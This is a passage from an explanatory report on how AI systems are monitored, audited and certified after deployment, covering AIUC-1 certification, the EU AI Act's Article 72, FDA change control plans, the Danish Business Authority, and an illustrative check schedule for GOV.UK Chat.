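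Auditors can plant only the kinds of faults they can imagine, so the monitor may detect a smaller share of real faults than of planted ones. Reading a random sample of conversations the monitor cleared is a useful second check.

### Certificates that depend on continuing tests

Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, has designed a certificate that depends on continuously collected evidence. In its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, people first identify the risks of a particular machine-learning system and turn them into measurable requirements. Software then collects evidence about the data, the model, its performance and its robustness, and sends it in a standard format to an outside auditing body. The assessment is also automated, and the resulting reports go to a governing authority, which decides whether to issue or revoke the certificate.

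Fraunhofer FOKUS argues that this closes the gaps between traditional audits, which it says usually take place every six to twelve months. That claim is fair only for the risks that people identified at the start. The institute describes the method but reports no results from its use.

AIUC-1 is a commercial certificate for AI agents, launched in 2025 by a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and already in use. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells customer-service assistants, certification takes roughly four to ten weeks and lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. The tests check for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to malicious instructions.

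AIUC runs the technical tests, which use thousands of scenarios, while people at accredited firms such as Schellman do the audit. BSI, another of these firms, examines a company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. The AIUC-1 standard also requires companies to have an alert system that sends high-risk outputs to a person for review, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

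Quarterly tests are frequent for a certification but too infrequent to catch regressions reliably. If the testing takes one day per quarter, a fault that lasts 34 days, as Claude Code's reduced reasoning did, has about a 37% chance of being present on that day. A four-day fault has about a 4% chance. The certificate therefore can't replace the company's own monitoring.

The published results give little evidence about whether certification prevents failures. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* reports that the legal AI company Harvey passed more than 3,000 evaluations and that the coding company Cursor went through thousands. PowerToFly sells access to human experts for this kind of evaluation. If Harvey's product passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate on similar tests below 0.1%. Its failure rate when lawyers use it could be very different.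 A comparison of later incidents at certified companies and at similar uncertified ones would be better evidence.

In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over areas such as security. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they consider it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai calls the offering a promising step, but Desai's firm, Schellman, was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor.

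The claim of independence is open to dispute. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The customer chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies taking payment from the companies they rated, which helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

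AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a real incentive, but it works only for failures that lead to claims. An insurer loses nothing when a user follows bad advice and never complains, or when the certified company didn't buy the insurance.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to monitor them throughout their life. Providers must collect and analyse performance data so that they can tell whether a system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider writes a monitoring plan and chooses how much of the work to automate.

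The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but did not change when Article 72's monitoring duty starts. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists that duty as applying from 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Until the rules apply, providers have little to measure compliance against, so December 2027 is the more realistic start date for most of them.

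The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that providers must still keep a monitoring system and plan, but that guidance with a template will replace the binding template planned under the Act. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish the guidance, three months before the first deadline. Technical standards are late too. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management.

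A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Providers will therefore have to decide which changes are significant, a question that is also unsettled for auditors with expiring certificates. Replacing a hiring tool's model could well be a significant design change, while editing its instructions might not be, even if the edit did more harm. There are no results yet by which to judge Article 72.

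### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can settle some of these questions beforehand. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan.

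For example, a plan might let a manufacturer retrain software that finds lung nodules, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of the nodules in a set of expert-labelled scans. Software can run that test after every update. The FDA's reviewers have already approved this kind of change and the test. The manufacturer would normally need a new review to have the software diagnose a different disease.

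This works best for a product with a narrow purpose and answers that experts can confirm. Listing every acceptable change in advance would be much harder for a general assistant. Authorisation is also only evidence that reviewers accepted the plan. Finding out whether updated devices work as well in hospitals would require patient data.

### The Danish Business Authority

The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, adopted AI earlier than most public bodies. *The Danish Business Authority’s Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes the agency's strategies for evaluating systems already in use and makes four recommendations for other organisations. The paper addresses drift, which can make a system's decisions increasingly inaccurate or biased.

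Suppose an agency uses software to spot errors in company accounts, and new accounting rules change what counts as a correct filing. The software may begin to flag correct filings even though nobody has modified it. A count of flags would show that something had changed, but someone who knows the new rules would have to judge whether the flags were right.

The Danish case is a useful documented example of a public body continuing to evaluate its systems after launch. It can't show how much difference the evaluations made, because that would require a comparison with similar systems that nobody evaluated.

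### Objections to combining them

A combined system may come to check mainly what is easiest to measure. Each audit finding that becomes a test makes the company's dashboard look more complete, and the next auditors may be tempted to look at nothing else. Similarly, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the AIUC-1 certification's requirements on safety and harm to society. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. A contract could also reserve a fifth of the auditors' time for subjects that no existing test covers. That would help, though auditors on a fixed fee would still have a reason to prefer quick checks.

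Staff may ignore alerts, and adding monitors makes this more likely. Ten monitors that each run once a day with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a month. The company can give every alert an owner and a deadline, and delete monitors whose alerts never lead to action. Auditors can check the log to see whether staff are ignoring alerts. Even an ignored alert can later help auditors establish when a fault began.

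The objection that customers may read too much into a certificate is harder to answer. Fin warns that AIUC-1 is not "a blanket guarantee" and advises buyers to read the report for its scope and test results. Zeltser advises them to ask for the latest quarterly retest as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A large company with a security team can do this, but a person asking a chatbot about a refund can't and will probably never see the report. A public register showing whether a certificate was current and what it covered would be easier for users to check, but most of them wouldn't look at that either.

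### One year of checks for GOV.UK Chat

The schedule below is an illustration, not GDS's own plan. It assumes 20,000 conversations a day and one reviewer who spends each morning reading them.

| When | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Runs a one-token probe, and starts the full test suite if the model seems to have changed | Investigate if the suite finds a drop |
| Nightly | Runs 600 stored questions and scores each topic separately | Respond to any alert within a day |
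| Every working day | Grades 1% of the previous day's conversations | Read 25 graded conversations at random and up to 25 that the grader flagged |
| At every change | Compares the old and new versions, then runs a canary release | Decide whether to continue, and check which audit findings have lapsed |
| Monthly | Rescores a fixed set of human-labelled answers to see whether the grader has changed | Replace 100 of the 600 questions and plant a few faults to test the alerts |

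The 25 random conversations a day add up to about 500 human labels a month, enough to correct the grader's average with prediction-powered inference. If the grader is as accurate as the one in the earlier example, the margin of error on each month's accuracy estimate will be about 2.6 percentage points. The calculation must exclude the flagged conversations.

The year begins in April, when the British tax year starts:

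| Month | Event | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| April | Tax thresholds and benefit rates change | Software lists every stored answer that relies on an edited page, and staff correct the answers |
| June and July | Outside auditors visit | They interview staff, read the alert log, regrade a sample and write their own questions |
| August | The auditors report | The team repairs faults, adds permanent tests and records when each finding will lapse |
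| October | GDS adopts a new model (an assumption) | The accuracy and tax-advice findings lapse, and the auditors re-examine only those two |
| December | The auditors follow up | They use the questions they saved, from ordinary accounts and without notice |
| January | Many people file tax returns before the deadline on the 31st | A second reviewer reads tax conversations, and the team postpones optional changes |
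| March | The team plans the next year | It reviews its monitors and decides how often to run each check |

The rush of tax questions in January could change overall accuracy by itself, so the team should compare each topic's score with its December score before crediting the new model with an improvement.

By March, the team will have its own record of how often faults began and how long they lasted, which it can use in the best-interval formula instead of guesses. If the nightly suite found nothing all year that the daily readers hadn't already noticed, the team should test the suite with planted faults before running it less often.
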